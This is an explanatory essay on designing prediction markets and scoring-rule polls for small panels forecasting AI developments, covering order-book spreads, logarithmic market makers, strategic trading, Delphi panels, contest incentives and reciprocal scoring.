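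One insider among a hundred equally active traders creates a spread of 1 cent, but one among three creates a spread of 33 cents, with a bid of 33 and an ask of 67. At those prices, someone who has good reason to think the event is 60% likely can't expect to profit by buying or selling, so their knowledge never affects the price. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) credits Copeland and Galai with the general point that traders stay out when their edge is smaller than the spread.

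If everyone knows that one trader always knows the answer, nobody else should trade. Galanis (2025) shows in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* that this holds even for people who started with different opinions. A market on METR's next result would come close to this situation if everyone knew that an employee who had seen the result was trading.

The fear of insiders has some basis. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports insider-trading charges against an employee accused of using company data. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that flagged 1,950 as possible insiders, about one in 900. It also reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved questions of the form "Will X happen by date Y?" Many AI questions take that form, but so do many others, so the figure doesn't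 show that such questions are unusually risky.

In busy markets, the effect on spreads is hard to detect. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* tried to isolate the part of the spread due to informed trading in Polymarket's 100 largest markets by volume, and got a median of about zero. That fits the formula if insiders are a tiny share of the traders there. We can infer little from it about a market with eight traders, where one insider would be a large share.

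### Whose beliefs does the price average?

Even when people do trade, the price depends on their stakes as well as their beliefs. Suppose a researcher with $100 thinks an event is 80% likely, and an investor with $900 thinks it is 30% likely. The simple average of their forecasts is 55%. If both have log utility, a moderate dislike of risk that leads them to stake amounts proportional to their wealth, the price is the wealth-weighted average, 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%.

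If they care only about expected profit, the price is 30%. The researcher spends all $100 on "yes", but the investor will sell as much as that buys at any price above 30 cents. The researcher could be 99% sure and the price would be the same. (Both calculations assume that traders take the price as given, which two people bargaining with each other probably wouldn't.)

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analysed traders of this second type in a large market. The price settles at the value p where traders who believe the probability is above p hold a share p of the money. The average belief can then be anywhere between p² and 2p − p², which is 25% to 75% at a price of 50 cents. It is near 25% if half the money belongs to traders who put the probability just above 50% and half to traders who are nearly certain the event won't happen.

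Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had chosen the most extreme case. When beliefs were spread over 10 percentage points and traders were realistically risk-averse, the price was usually within a percentage point of the average belief. The gap grew as beliefs spread further apart. Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, also found that realistic risk aversion removes most of the gap between the price and the average belief. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objected that a price only has to predict well, even if it differs from the average belief.

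That last reply is right about what an organiser should want, but these replies are less reassuring for specialised AI questions. Beliefs on such questions can vary widely, as the LEAP experts' forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems did. With five traders, one rich person can also dominate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that wealth-weighting may help if accurate traders have grown richer over time, but a METR researcher making a first trade has had no chance to profit from earlier ones.

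### Money tied up for years

Traders give up interest on money tied up in distant questions. This discourages trading, and it can also distort prices because the two sides of a bet tie up different amounts. At a price of 5 cents, "yes" costs 5 cents and "no" costs 95. Suppose every trader thinks the US government has a 2% chance of nationalising an AI company before 2030, but the price is 5 cents. Buying "no" earns an expected 3 cents on 95, or about 3% over several years. A savings account pays more, so the price can stay at 5 cents even though every trader thinks it is too high.

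The same effect makes prices too low for very likely events, so it pushes prices on distant questions toward 50%. Maresca reports that Page and Clemen found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points on the exchange Intrade, at prices of 20 and 80 cents in markets with more than 100 days to run.

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. Maresca tested such payments in simulated double auctions, each with ten AI traders, at a time when Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket paid 4%. The true probability was 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw 200 random draws from it. The traders could also put money into a safe asset or a risky one.

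| | Resolves in 4 days | Resolves in 2 years | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Final spread | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

Paying interest removed most of the extra error and brought most of the money back, though the improvement in the final spread was not statistically significant. It therefore looks like a good remedy for tied-up money. But Maresca's traders got their evidence free and were prompted to trade in every round. Interest would do little to persuade an expert to spend an afternoon working for an expected profit of $20, and a 4% rate does not compensate people for tying up money they would otherwise hold in shares.

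### Spreads and depth in 2026

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) explain in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that Polymarket now runs an order book. Some recent papers wrongly describe it as using Hanson's logarithmic rule, perhaps because it used an automated market maker in its early days.

On Polymarket, the median spread for contracts priced near 50 cents was about 2 cents in early 2026, according to *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*. For contracts under 10 cents, it was about 18% of the price. For those between 30 and 40 cents, it was 26%, or roughly 9 cents, but only 21 markets were in this group. Spreads on specialised questions are probably wider, because the sample of 600 markets excluded those with fewer than 100 trades in four weeks, and more than half of the sample was about cryptocurrency.

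The spread only measures the cost of a small trade. A large order uses up the best offers and moves on to worse ones, and in the median market the best prices held only about 14% of the contracts on offer at the ten best price levels. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this effect on 24 September 2026 for long shots, contracts priced between half a cent and 5 cents. In the 159 markets with at least $100,000 in standing offers, buying 10,000 contracts cost a median of 1.12 times the midpoint price. In the other 514 it cost a median of 6.6 times the midpoint, and 27 of those markets couldn't fill the order. At 6.6 times, someone buying 10,000 contracts with a midpoint of 2 cents would spend $1,320, or about 13 cents each. A published probability of 2% in such a market is a poor guide to the price of a large bet.

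The evidence on Kalshi is less complete. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that only 16% of large trades in Kalshi's political markets were filled at more than one price level. That may be because many contracts were on offer at each price, or because traders limited their orders to what was available. Kalshi charges a fee of 7 cents × p(1 − p) per contract, where p is the price in dollars, rounded up on each order. At a price of 50 cents, the fee is about 1.75 cents per contract.

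Costs like these weaken the link between knowing more and earning more. Gu and colleagues point to leaderboards where AI agents trade on their own forecasts. Every agent lost money, although several forecast more accurately than the market. The size and choice of bets also contributed to the losses, since Gu and colleagues show that some common betting strategies can lose money on good forecasts even when trading is free.

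### When a few traders are enough

A double auction with few traders is most likely to work when it has a single yes-or-no contract that resolves soon. If an organiser divides METR's next result into six ranges, each with its own contract, eight traders must keep six order books filled. The traders also need a reason to trade, such as a risk to insure against, a subsidy, or a strong disagreement about the same public evidence. It helps if none of them is likely to know the answer already.

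An organiser can also collect orders until a set time and then match them at one price. Aldridge cites theoretical work by Madhavan showing that pooling orders can keep trade going when differences in information would shut down a continuous market. But when Taiwan's stock exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading in 2020, liquidity and price efficiency improved for small and medium-sized companies. Those auctions took place seconds apart, however, while a weekly auction for eight specialists would mainly address the problem that they are rarely online together.

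An order book can fail to use some of what its traders know, even in good conditions. In Maresca's simulations, an estimate from one trader's 200 draws would typically miss the true probability by about 1.2 percentage points, and the average of all ten traders' draws by about 0.4. The final price missed by 2.0 points, even when the contract resolved in four days.

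## How does a logarithmic market maker work with few traders?

After the company announced the delay, Ana, Ben and Chloe all thought the last price of 60 cents was too high, but none of them would buy at a price the others would accept. If a logarithmic market maker had been quoting 60 cents, each of them could have sold to it immediately. Each wanted a 10-cent margin, so Ana would have stopped selling at 55 cents, Ben at 50 and Chloe at 42. The final price of 42 cents would have implied a probability of 42%, close to their average belief of 39%.

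*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) considers an even thinner market, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they don't, so nobody will bet against that person. Hanson's solution was a scoring rule that people share in sequence. Anyone can replace the current forecast and receive the score for the new one if they pay the previous forecaster's score. The sponsor then pays only the last person.

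Companies that ran internal markets adopted the market maker. Ken Kittlitz of Consensus Point, which sells software for such markets, reported at least ten times as many trades in markets with the market maker as in those without it. Hanson quotes this in The Journal of Prediction Markets' *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009). Kittlitz's company has an interest in this claim, and more trades don't necessarily mean better forecasts, but the claim fits the theory that people often stay out of order books because they have no one to trade with.

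### From the cost function to the price

Suppose a question has n possible outcomes, and the market maker sells shares that each pay $1 if a particular outcome happens. Let qᵢ be the number of shares in outcome i that traders hold. The cost function is:

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

Traders pay the amount by which their purchase raises C. The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity parameter. The price of outcome i is the rate at which C rises as people buy shares in it, which is the derivative:

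pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

The prices of the n outcomes always add up to 1, and buying one outcome lowers the prices of the others. Before anyone has traded, each price is 1/n.

Taking the logarithm of the price gives ln pᵢ = qᵢ/b − C/b, so C = qᵢ − b ln pᵢ. Now suppose someone's trade moves the price of outcome i from pᵢ to pᵢ′, and outcome i happens. The trader collects the rise in qᵢ, having paid the rise in C. The profit is:

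(qᵢ′ − qᵢ) − (C′ − C) = b ln pᵢ′ − b ln pᵢ

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gave probability p to the outcome that happens scores b ln p. The trader's profit is therefore the score of the new price minus the score of the old one.

On a yes-or-no question, dividing the price of "yes" by the price of "no" shows that the log-odds equal (q_yes − q_no)/b, so each share of "yes" raises the log-odds by 1/b. With b = 100, moving the price from 50% to 80% raises the log-odds from 0 to ln 4, or 1.386, and takes 138.6 shares. If the answer is "no", the shares are worthless and the trader loses their full cost, 100 ln(0.5/0.2) = $91.6. If the answer is "yes", the shares pay $138.6, for a gain of $47.0.

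The trader could also have stopped earlier or gone further. For someone who believes the event is 80% likely, the choices look like this:

| Price moved from 50% to | Cost | Gain if "yes" | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $22.3 | $18.2 | $10.1 |
| 70% | $51.1 | $33.6 | $16.7 |
| 80% | $91.6 | $47.0 | $19.3 |
| 90% | $160.9 | $58.8 | $14.8 |

The expected profit is highest at 80%, because every share bought below 80 cents costs less than this trader thinks it is worth and every share above 80 cents costs more. People therefore do best by moving the price to the probability they believe is right, as long as they trade only once, care only about expected profit and have no outside stake in the price or the outcome.

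### What the sponsor can lose

Traders' profits are the sponsor's losses. If one trader moves the price from 50% to 60% and another moves it to 80%, their combined profit when the answer is "yes" is b ln(0.6/0.5) + b ln(0.8/0.6) = b ln(0.8/0.5), because the intermediate price cancels. Hanson showed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) that intermediate prices cancel however many people trade, so the sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last prices.

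The sponsor loses most when the final price of the correct outcome is 1. Starting from equal prices of 1/n, the loss is then b ln 1 − b ln(1/n) = b ln n. With b = 100 and two outcomes, it is $69.3. With a final "yes" price of 0.8 in the same market, the sponsor loses $47.0 if the answer is yes and makes $91.6 if it is no.

Starting from unequal prices raises the sponsor's maximum loss but can lower the expected loss. If the sponsor opens the market at 5% and traders become certain of "yes", the loss is 100 ln 20 = $300. But if 5% was a well-calibrated estimate, this happens one time in twenty, and the expected loss is at most $20. Hanson recommends opening at the sponsor's own probability, because otherwise the first trader gets paid for information the sponsor already had.

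### Choosing b

Suppose three traders have $50 each, and the price starts at 50%. Spending x dollars on "yes" multiplies the price of "no" by e^(−x/b), which gives:

| | b = 10 | b = 100 | b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price after all three, believing 80%, have traded | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| Price if one overconfident trader spends $50 on "yes" | 99.7% | 69.7% | 52.4% |
| Expected profit from correctly moving 50% to 80% | $1.93 | $19.3 | $193 |
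| Sponsor's maximum loss | $6.93 | $69.3 | $693 |

When b is 10, one overconfident person can move the price almost to certainty. Either of the others could bring it back to 80% for $2.20, with an expected profit of $6.41, but only if they are still watching. The price mostly shows what the last trader thought. When b is 1,000, the price reaches only 57% even when all three agree on 80% and spend everything they have. Nobody could tell from that price whether the traders were unsure or had run out of money.

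With b at 100, the first trader runs out of money at 69.7%, the second takes the price to 80%, and the third has no reason to trade. That is a good result for the sponsor, but the whole correction earns an expected profit of $19.3, which is a poor reward for expertise. To offer $200 for the same correction, the sponsor needs a b of about 1,040 and has to risk $719, and the expert has to stake $951. The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that b should reflect how important the question is, since b sets how much effort people will put into answering. That makes sense for a sponsor, but a high b only works if the informed people can afford the trades.

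Berg and Proebsting, who ran prediction markets at Microsoft, describe a rule of thumb in The Journal of Prediction Markets. They estimate how much money the active traders have and set b so that, if everyone spent all of it on one outcome, the price would reach 99%. With K dollars and a starting price of p₀:

b = K / ln((1 − p₀)/0.01)

In the paper's example, 20 traders have 10,000 virtual dollars each and the question has four outcomes, so the liquidity parameter b is about 46,300 virtual dollars. Choosing b is difficult because it requires guessing how many people will take part. If only four of the 20 do, they can raise the price of one outcome to at most 68%, even if they spend everything on it.

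Hanson, commenting on their article, thought too little liquidity did less harm than too much. When b is too low, people who want to trade more have to wait for each other or for the price to return. When b is too high, the market maker may trade with only one side, because the price never moves far enough to attract the other. This is a good reason to start with a low b when there are only a handful of traders with small budgets, though it also gives them little reason to do research.

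### Reasons to wait or bluff

Someone who can trade repeatedly may do better by hiding what they know. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, found that whether hiding it helps depends on how the traders' evidence is related.

Suppose the question is whether a company has finished training a model, and the price starts at 50%. Farah and Gabe have each heard from a different source. Each source is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. With b = 100, whoever trades first expects to make about $19.30 and whoever trades second about $12.60, because the second source partly repeats the first. Both therefore want to trade immediately.

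Now suppose the company will release the model by June only if it passes a safety review and also gets enough chips. The two are independent and each has a 50% chance, so the price starts at 25%. Farah knows the result of the review, and Gabe knows whether the chips are coming. If Farah trades first and honestly, she moves the price to 50% (pass) or 0% (fail), with an expected profit of $21.6. Gabe can then work out the review result from the price. Half the time the price is 50%, and he then knows the answer and makes $69.3, so his expected profit is $34.7. If Farah waits for Gabe to trade first, she expects to make $34.7 instead of $21.6.

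The sources in the first example are conditionally independent, which means that once the true answer is known, one source's report doesn't help predict the other's. Chen and colleagues proved that in such cases honest, immediate trading is the only equilibrium, the only set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only their own. In the second example, the pieces of evidence are independent of each other and jointly determine the answer, and they showed that honest, immediate trading is then generally not an equilibrium. Traders may wait, or bluff by betting against their own evidence and later profit from the people they misled.

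Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013) found in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* that when the number of rounds is fixed, everyone instead tries to be the last to reveal what they know. A trader whose last turn comes after someone else's reveals nothing until the other person has finished.

This is a problem for specialised AI questions, because a market on them helps most by combining what different people know. One person may know how METR picks its tasks, and another may know when a lab will let METR test its next model. However, Gao and colleagues assume that every trader knows the order of trading and how all the evidence fits together. Three researchers who check a market once a week know much less than that, and a trader who waits also risks the news being announced first. So some will probably just trade on what they believe.

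Chen and colleagues propose multiplying the profit on each successive trade by a shrinking factor, so that later trades pay less. If Farah can trade first and third, and Gabe second, she prefers to be honest in her first trade when each trade pays less than 79% of the rate for the one before. The shrinking factor also reduces the reward for someone who brings real news late, which is a serious drawback on a question that stays open for a year.

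### Risk aversion and the last trade

A risk-averse trader stops trading before the price reaches their belief. Suppose a trader has log utility, a moderate form of risk aversion, and believes an event is 80% likely. With b = 100 and a starting price of 50%, a trader with $1,000 moves the price to about 78%, while one with $200 moves it only to about 71%. More traders with the same belief would push it further. With only one or two, the published probability stays too close to the sponsor's starting price.

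A lower b reduces this problem because people can move the price with smaller stakes. Hanson also suggests paying traders in lottery tickets. If each dollar of winnings buys the same chance of a fixed prize, a trader who wants the prize should maximise expected winnings, however much they dislike risk. Berg and Proebsting tried this and found that traders became frustrated when people with small balances won. As a compromise, Berg and Proebsting sometimes offered a large prize by lottery and a smaller one for the top trader.

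The price also depends heavily on whoever trades last. Suppose careful traders have brought it to 80%, and someone who misread the question moves it to 30%. With b = 100, a person who still believes 80% expects to make $53.4 by moving it back. In a busy market, somebody would do so within minutes. In a market with five traders, the others may have stopped looking, or may already have as much money at risk as they want. The organiser could publish the average price over the last week instead of the final price, but that would give too little weight to any news that arrived during the week.

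### Contracts that hide what traders know

Even honest, attentive traders who don't mind risk can settle on a wrong price if the contract combines their information badly. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) gives an example with two traders and four equally likely states of the world.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if exactly one of two AI labs publishes the weights of its next model. Each lab has a 50% chance of doing so, independently of the other. Farah knows whether the first lab will publish, and Gabe knows whether the second will.

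| | Second lab publishes | Second lab doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First lab publishes | $0 | $1 |
| First lab doesn't | $1 | $0 |

Whatever Farah knows about the first lab, she still thinks the contract has a 50% chance of paying, because the outcome also depends on the second lab. Gabe is in the same position. If the price is 50 cents, neither wants to trade, so neither learns anything from the other. Their combined information would give the answer with certainty, but the price stays at 50 cents however long the market runs.

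A contract is separable if this can't happen. Traders agree on the value of a separable contract only when that value reflects their pooled information (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012, *Designing Informative Securities*). More exactly, a contract is non-separable if, under some set of starting probabilities, every trader expects the same value v whatever they have learned, although the contract may turn out to be worth something else.

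Ostrovsky proved that for separable contracts, the price approaches the value implied by the traders' pooled information in every equilibrium, even when traders bluff and delay. If the price settled anywhere else, at least one trader could expect to profit by moving it, and would eventually do so. But the proof assumes that traders can make an unlimited number of trades before the market closes, so it doesn't cover a market where three people trade twice each.

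The failure with the two labs seems to depend on the chances being exactly 50%. If each lab is more likely than not to publish, Farah's knowledge changes her estimate, and her trade reveals what she knows. *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market* (2020) shows that contracts of this form can reach the correct price when the starting probabilities are uneven. In practice, the problem remains when the chances are close to 50%. If each lab has a 51% chance of publishing and b is 100, Farah expects to make only about 2 cents by trading honestly, which even a small fee would wipe out.

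Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) show that small changes in traders' private information can destroy separability, and study whether letting traders acquire more information solves the problem. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, in theory and in an experiment, that separable contracts can also fail when traders have vague beliefs and dislike ambiguity. A trader who thinks the probability could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and judges each bet by its worst case, won't trade at any price in that range, so the final price can depend on the sponsor's starting price.

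For the two labs, the organiser can offer a contract on each lab. Farah and Gabe will each move one price to 0 or 1, and readers can work out the combination. Alternatively, one market maker can cover all four combinations. Its maximum loss is 100 ln 4 = $138.6, the same as for two separate yes-or-no markets at $69.3 each. Hanson proved that, in general, with b held constant, a logarithmic market maker covering every combination of a set of questions costs the sponsor no more than separate market makers for each question.

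### Manifold's formula and adjustable liquidity

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) explains the constant-product rule that Manifold's market maker follows. The market maker holds y shares of "yes" and n shares of "no", and the price of "yes" is n/(n + y). Suppose it starts with 100 of each and a trader spends 100 units of play money on "yes". The market maker turns the money into 100 new shares of each kind, so it now holds 200 of each. It then gives the trader 150 "yes" shares, enough to bring the product of its holdings back to 100 × 100. It now holds 50 shares of "yes" and 200 of "no", so the price of "yes" is 200/250 = 80%.

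The most the sponsor can lose is the 100 put in at the start. To compare the two formulas fairly, suppose the sponsor is willing to lose $69.3 under either:

| Cost of moving "yes" from 50% to | Logarithmic (b = 100) | Constant product |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $22.3 | $15.6 |
| 80% | $91.6 | $69.3 |
| 95% | $230 | $233 |
| 99% | $391 | $620 |

For the same subsidy, moving the price costs traders less near 50% under the constant-product rule than under the logarithmic rule, but reaching 99% costs much more. This protects better against one overconfident person, though it makes it harder for a few well-informed people to show that something is nearly certain. Traders have the same incentive to be honest, since a single risk-neutral trader keeps buying until the price equals their belief. Traders can still gain by waiting.

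An organiser who can't predict how many people will trade might want to adjust b later. Berg and Proebsting raise b as money enters the market. Changing b alone would change the prices, so the market maker also resets its share counts to qᵢ = b ln pᵢ plus a constant, which keeps the prices the same.

Raising b can be expensive when the price is far from 50%. Suppose traders move the price to 80% with b = 10, and the sponsor then raises b to 100. If the answer is "no" and traders discover this, the sponsor loses 100 ln(1/0.2) = $160.9, less the $9.2 gained earlier. The net loss is about $152, whereas the sponsor could have lost at most $69.3 if b had been 100 from the start.

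Traders can also exploit a rise in b that they see coming, as Hanson warned. Suppose the price of an event is 50%, and a trader thinks that is the right probability. While b is 10, the trader pushes the price to 80%, for an expected loss of $2.2. After b rises to 100, the trader moves the price back to 50%, for an expected profit of $22.3. The trader expects to take about $20 from the sponsor without revealing any information. Berg and Proebsting limit the size and frequency of their changes to b, mainly so that traders don't think the market is changing radically, but this also gives traders less to exploit.

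Lowering b on a fixed schedule avoids this trick, because a trader then loses more by pushing the price away than they gain by bringing it back. The method is mathematically the same as Chen and colleagues' shrinking payments, and it doesn't increase the sponsor's maximum loss. But the price becomes easier to move near the end, when there may be little time to correct it.

Hanson points out that several market makers can operate in one order book. An organiser could run a market maker with a modest, fixed b so that a lone expert can always trade, and let people who disagree strongly bet larger amounts directly against each other.

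## How do scoring-rule polls get honest forecasts from a small panel?

In a scoring-rule poll, the organiser usually scores each person's forecast separately. Members don't have to put up money or find someone to bet against. A logarithmic market maker instead pays traders for improving on the last price, so what one person can earn depends on who traded before them. Poll members' incentive to be honest depends on the scoring rule and on how the organiser turns scores into pay.

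### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose someone believes an event has probability p and reports r. Their expected Brier score is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= p − 2pr + r²

= p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when r equals p, so honesty is best and the rule is proper.

Under the logarithmic rule, which the market maker uses, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only when r = p, so this rule is proper too.

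The two rules treat confident mistakes very differently. If the event doesn't happen, the penalties are:

| Forecast | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Under the logarithmic rule, one careless 100% can permanently ruin a member's record, so an organiser needs to cap forecasts at, say, 1% and 99%. But then nobody can report a 0.1% chance that an AI company will be nationalised. The Brier rule allows that forecast but gives people little reason to make it. If the organiser pays $100 per point, someone who believes 0.1% and says 1% loses less than a cent in expected pay. Under an uncapped logarithmic rule at the same rate, they would lose 67 cents.

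Proper rules also give little reward for effort unless the stakes are large. Suppose the organiser pays $100 × (1 − Brier score). Someone who knows nothing can say 50% and collect $75. If research would move their forecast to either 80% or 20%, their expected pay rises to $84, a gain of $9. To raise that gain to $200, the organiser would have to multiply the payments by about 22. The expert risks none of their own money, though, whereas a similar reward from the market maker required a stake of $951.

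The proof assumes that people care only about their expected pay. Someone who dislikes risk will move their answer towards 50%, because at 50% they earn the same whatever happens.

### What a poll collects

When Ana, Ben and Chloe put the probability at 45%, 40% and 32%, their order book produced no trades and the market maker's price stopped at 42%. A poll would have collected all three numbers. The organiser could then see how much the members disagreed, compare their past records, and try different ways of combining the answers.

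The drawback is that a poll also collects answers from people who know little. In a market, these people can stay out, and they lose money if they trade badly. In a panel of six, two people who answer out of politeness supply a third of the forecasts.

### Discussion and the Delphi method

If members answer alone, they can't copy each other, and anyone who wants a better score has to do some work. But they also can't combine what they know. In the earlier example, a company will release a model by June if and only if the model passes a safety review and the company gets enough chips. Each condition has a 50% chance of being met. Farah has learned that the model passed the review, and Gabe has learned that the chips are coming. Each says 50%, so the average is 50%, although together they know that the answer is yes.

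A second round can fix this. Farah sees that Gabe said 50% when someone without special information would have said 25%, so she can infer that he has good news about the chips. Gabe can make the same inference about her, and both move to 100%. If they also exchange written reasons, they don't have to infer what the other knows from the forecasts alone.

The Delphi method is a repeated poll that Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, trace to RAND and the US Air Force. Members answer privately, the organiser shows them a summary of the group's answers, usually with reasons, and they answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, but it may not last long among five specialists who know each other's opinions.

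Discussion makes people's errors more alike. Suppose five people start with errors whose correlation is 0.2, and discussion raises it to 0.6. The variance of their average then rises from 0.36 to 0.68 of an individual's variance, so discussion has to cut individual variance roughly in half to keep the average as accurate as before. It can easily do that when members hold different facts, as Farah and Gabe do, but probably not when they have all read the same public reports.

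An organiser can get some of both benefits by collecting independent answers first. In the COVID-19 policy forecasting tournament described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), forecasters had four days to work alone before they saw message boards and their team's forecasts.

If the organiser pays only for the last round, people can skip the research and wait to read what others found. Paying for the first round as well gives them a reason to do the research before the discussion. As long as each person's pay depends on their own score, they also lose nothing by then sharing what they know.

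### Updating over time

A panel's forecast of an export rule can be out of date within a week. Scoring only the final answers gives members no reason to update before the end. Averaging their scores over the life of the question rewards them for being right early, but some ways of averaging can make a proper scoring rule improper, meaning that members can expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs.

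Suppose an organiser asks whether an event will happen in the next two months, and closes the question as soon as it does. Chloe thinks there is a 20% chance in the first month and, if it hasn't happened by then, a 20% chance in the second, so her honest starting forecast is 36%. The organiser takes one forecast a month and averages the Brier scores over the months the question was open. If the event happens in the first month, Chloe's first forecast counts for her whole score. Otherwise, it counts for half. Because her first forecast counts for more when the event happens early, she gets her best expected score by starting at 47%.

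The organiser can remove this distortion by always dividing by two and giving everyone a perfect score for any month after the event. The first forecast then always counts for half, and Chloe does best by saying 36%.

### Paying the group for its average

In a shared-payoff poll, the organiser pays every member according to the accuracy of the group's final average forecast. Healy and colleagues designed a five-round version that did well in laboratory groups of three. In each round, members stated a probability for each outcome and then saw the group's average. They all received the same payment, based on how much better the final average scored under the logarithmic rule than a forecast giving every outcome equal probability.

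When panel members share a payoff based on their average forecast, none of them can profit from misleading the others, so they have good reason to share what they know. They may still exaggerate in the last round. Suppose four members say 50% and a fifth has good reason to believe 80%. If she says 80%, the average is 56%, but if she says 100%, it is 60%, which is closer to what she believes and gives everyone a better expected score. An organiser therefore has reason to doubt that individual answers in a shared-payoff poll are honest beliefs.

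Sharing the payoff can also reduce effort. Suppose the organiser pays $400 × (1 − Brier score), and each of five members can spend $20 worth of time to find a source that is right 80% of the time. The sources' errors are independent, and without research everyone would forecast 50%.

With individual pay and no discussion, research costs a member $20 and raises their expected pay by $36, so all five do it. With a shared payoff, one member's research raises everyone's expected pay by $36. A second member's research adds only about $17 each, because it partly repeats the first. The five members together would gain about $85 from it, but the member doing it would gain less than the $20 cost. So at most one member does the research, and each would prefer that someone else do it.

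If only one panel member does research, the panel's expected Brier score is 0.16, even if everyone adopts that member's forecast. A plain average of five independently researched forecasts would score about 0.11. Paying members individually has the same problem if they can read each other's findings before they answer.

A group can also fail to combine what its members do know. Healy and colleagues point out that a shared-payoff poll combines all the information in some equilibria and almost none in others, which are called babbling equilibria. If everyone treats the early answers as noise, nobody has a reason to make them informative, so everyone is right to ignore them. An organiser can make this less likely by asking for reasons along with the numbers, since a good reason is hard to mistake for noise.

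### Why a prize for first place distorts forecasts

When a single prize goes to the most accurate member, the best way to win may be to report something other than one's belief. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that a single payment does save transaction costs and sometimes avoids legal complications.

Suppose ten people forecast one event, the best Brier score wins $100, and nine of the forecasts range from 40% to 80%. Farah, the tenth forecaster, believes the probability is 70%. If she says so, she can't win, because the 80% forecast will beat her if the event happens and the 40% forecast will beat her if it doesn't. If she says 81%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 70% likely. Everyone else has a similar reason to give a more extreme forecast, so forecasts can end up far from what people believe.

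Adding ordinary pay for accuracy may not help much. If the organiser pays each member $100 × (1 − Brier score) on top of the prize, saying 81% lowers Farah's expected accuracy pay by $1.21 but raises her expected prize money by $70.

Using more questions reduces the role of luck, but according to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), contests won by the highest total score still don't always make honest forecasting the best way to win. AI questions may reduce luck less than the same number of unrelated questions would, because one surprise can settle many of them. A mediocre forecaster who raised every estimate of AI progress would have a good chance of winning in a year when progress was unexpectedly fast.

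According to *WOMAC* (2025), strong forecasters may also skew their answers to resemble those of weaker ones. For example, someone leading a single rival with one question left can guarantee first place by copying the rival's forecast.

To remove the incentive, an organiser can draw the winner by lot, with odds that depend on a proper score. Let each person's score be 1 minus their Brier score. With n people, a person's chance of winning is:

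1/n + (their score − the average score of the others)/n

The chances add up to 1, and none can be negative. Each person's chance rises in direct proportion to their own score, so an honest forecast gives them the best chance of winning. Farah's move from 70% to 81% would now lower her chance of winning by 0.12 percentage points.

But even a perfect forecaster among ten has at most a 20% chance of winning on one question. Research that turns a 50% forecast into 80% or 20% raises that chance by only 0.9 percentage points. With a $1,000 prize, the increase is worth $9, the same as when the organiser paid individual scores at $100 a point. *WOMAC* makes a related criticism of earlier honest contest designs, including Witkowski's, which all choose the winner partly at random. With a panel of ten, paying everyone for their own score seems simpler, unless there is a strong reason to make only one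 payment.

### Questions that resolve late or never

All these payments depend on someone declaring the outcome. An expert has little reason to work for a bonus due in 2034. The organiser could pay bonuses on related questions that resolve sooner, but people who forecast next year's AI models well may not be good at forecasting policy eight years away.

Questions about the effects of a policy may never resolve, as happened with Metaculus' question about AI progress under US computing restrictions. Even when such a question resolves, the answer can mislead, because a government may be more likely to restrict computing power if AI is advancing quickly. Forecasters could therefore expect faster progress in a world with restrictions even if they think restrictions slow it down.

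Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. That is closer to what a policymaker wants to know. But nobody can observe the answer, so the organiser can't score the forecasts against an outcome.

### Paying people to predict another group

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for these questions. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median. If people expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best guess at its answer is their own best guess at the truth. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range risks.

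These polls can fail because each person's best answer depends on what they expect the others to say. Suppose the organiser asks three people how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and pays them only if they all agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone.

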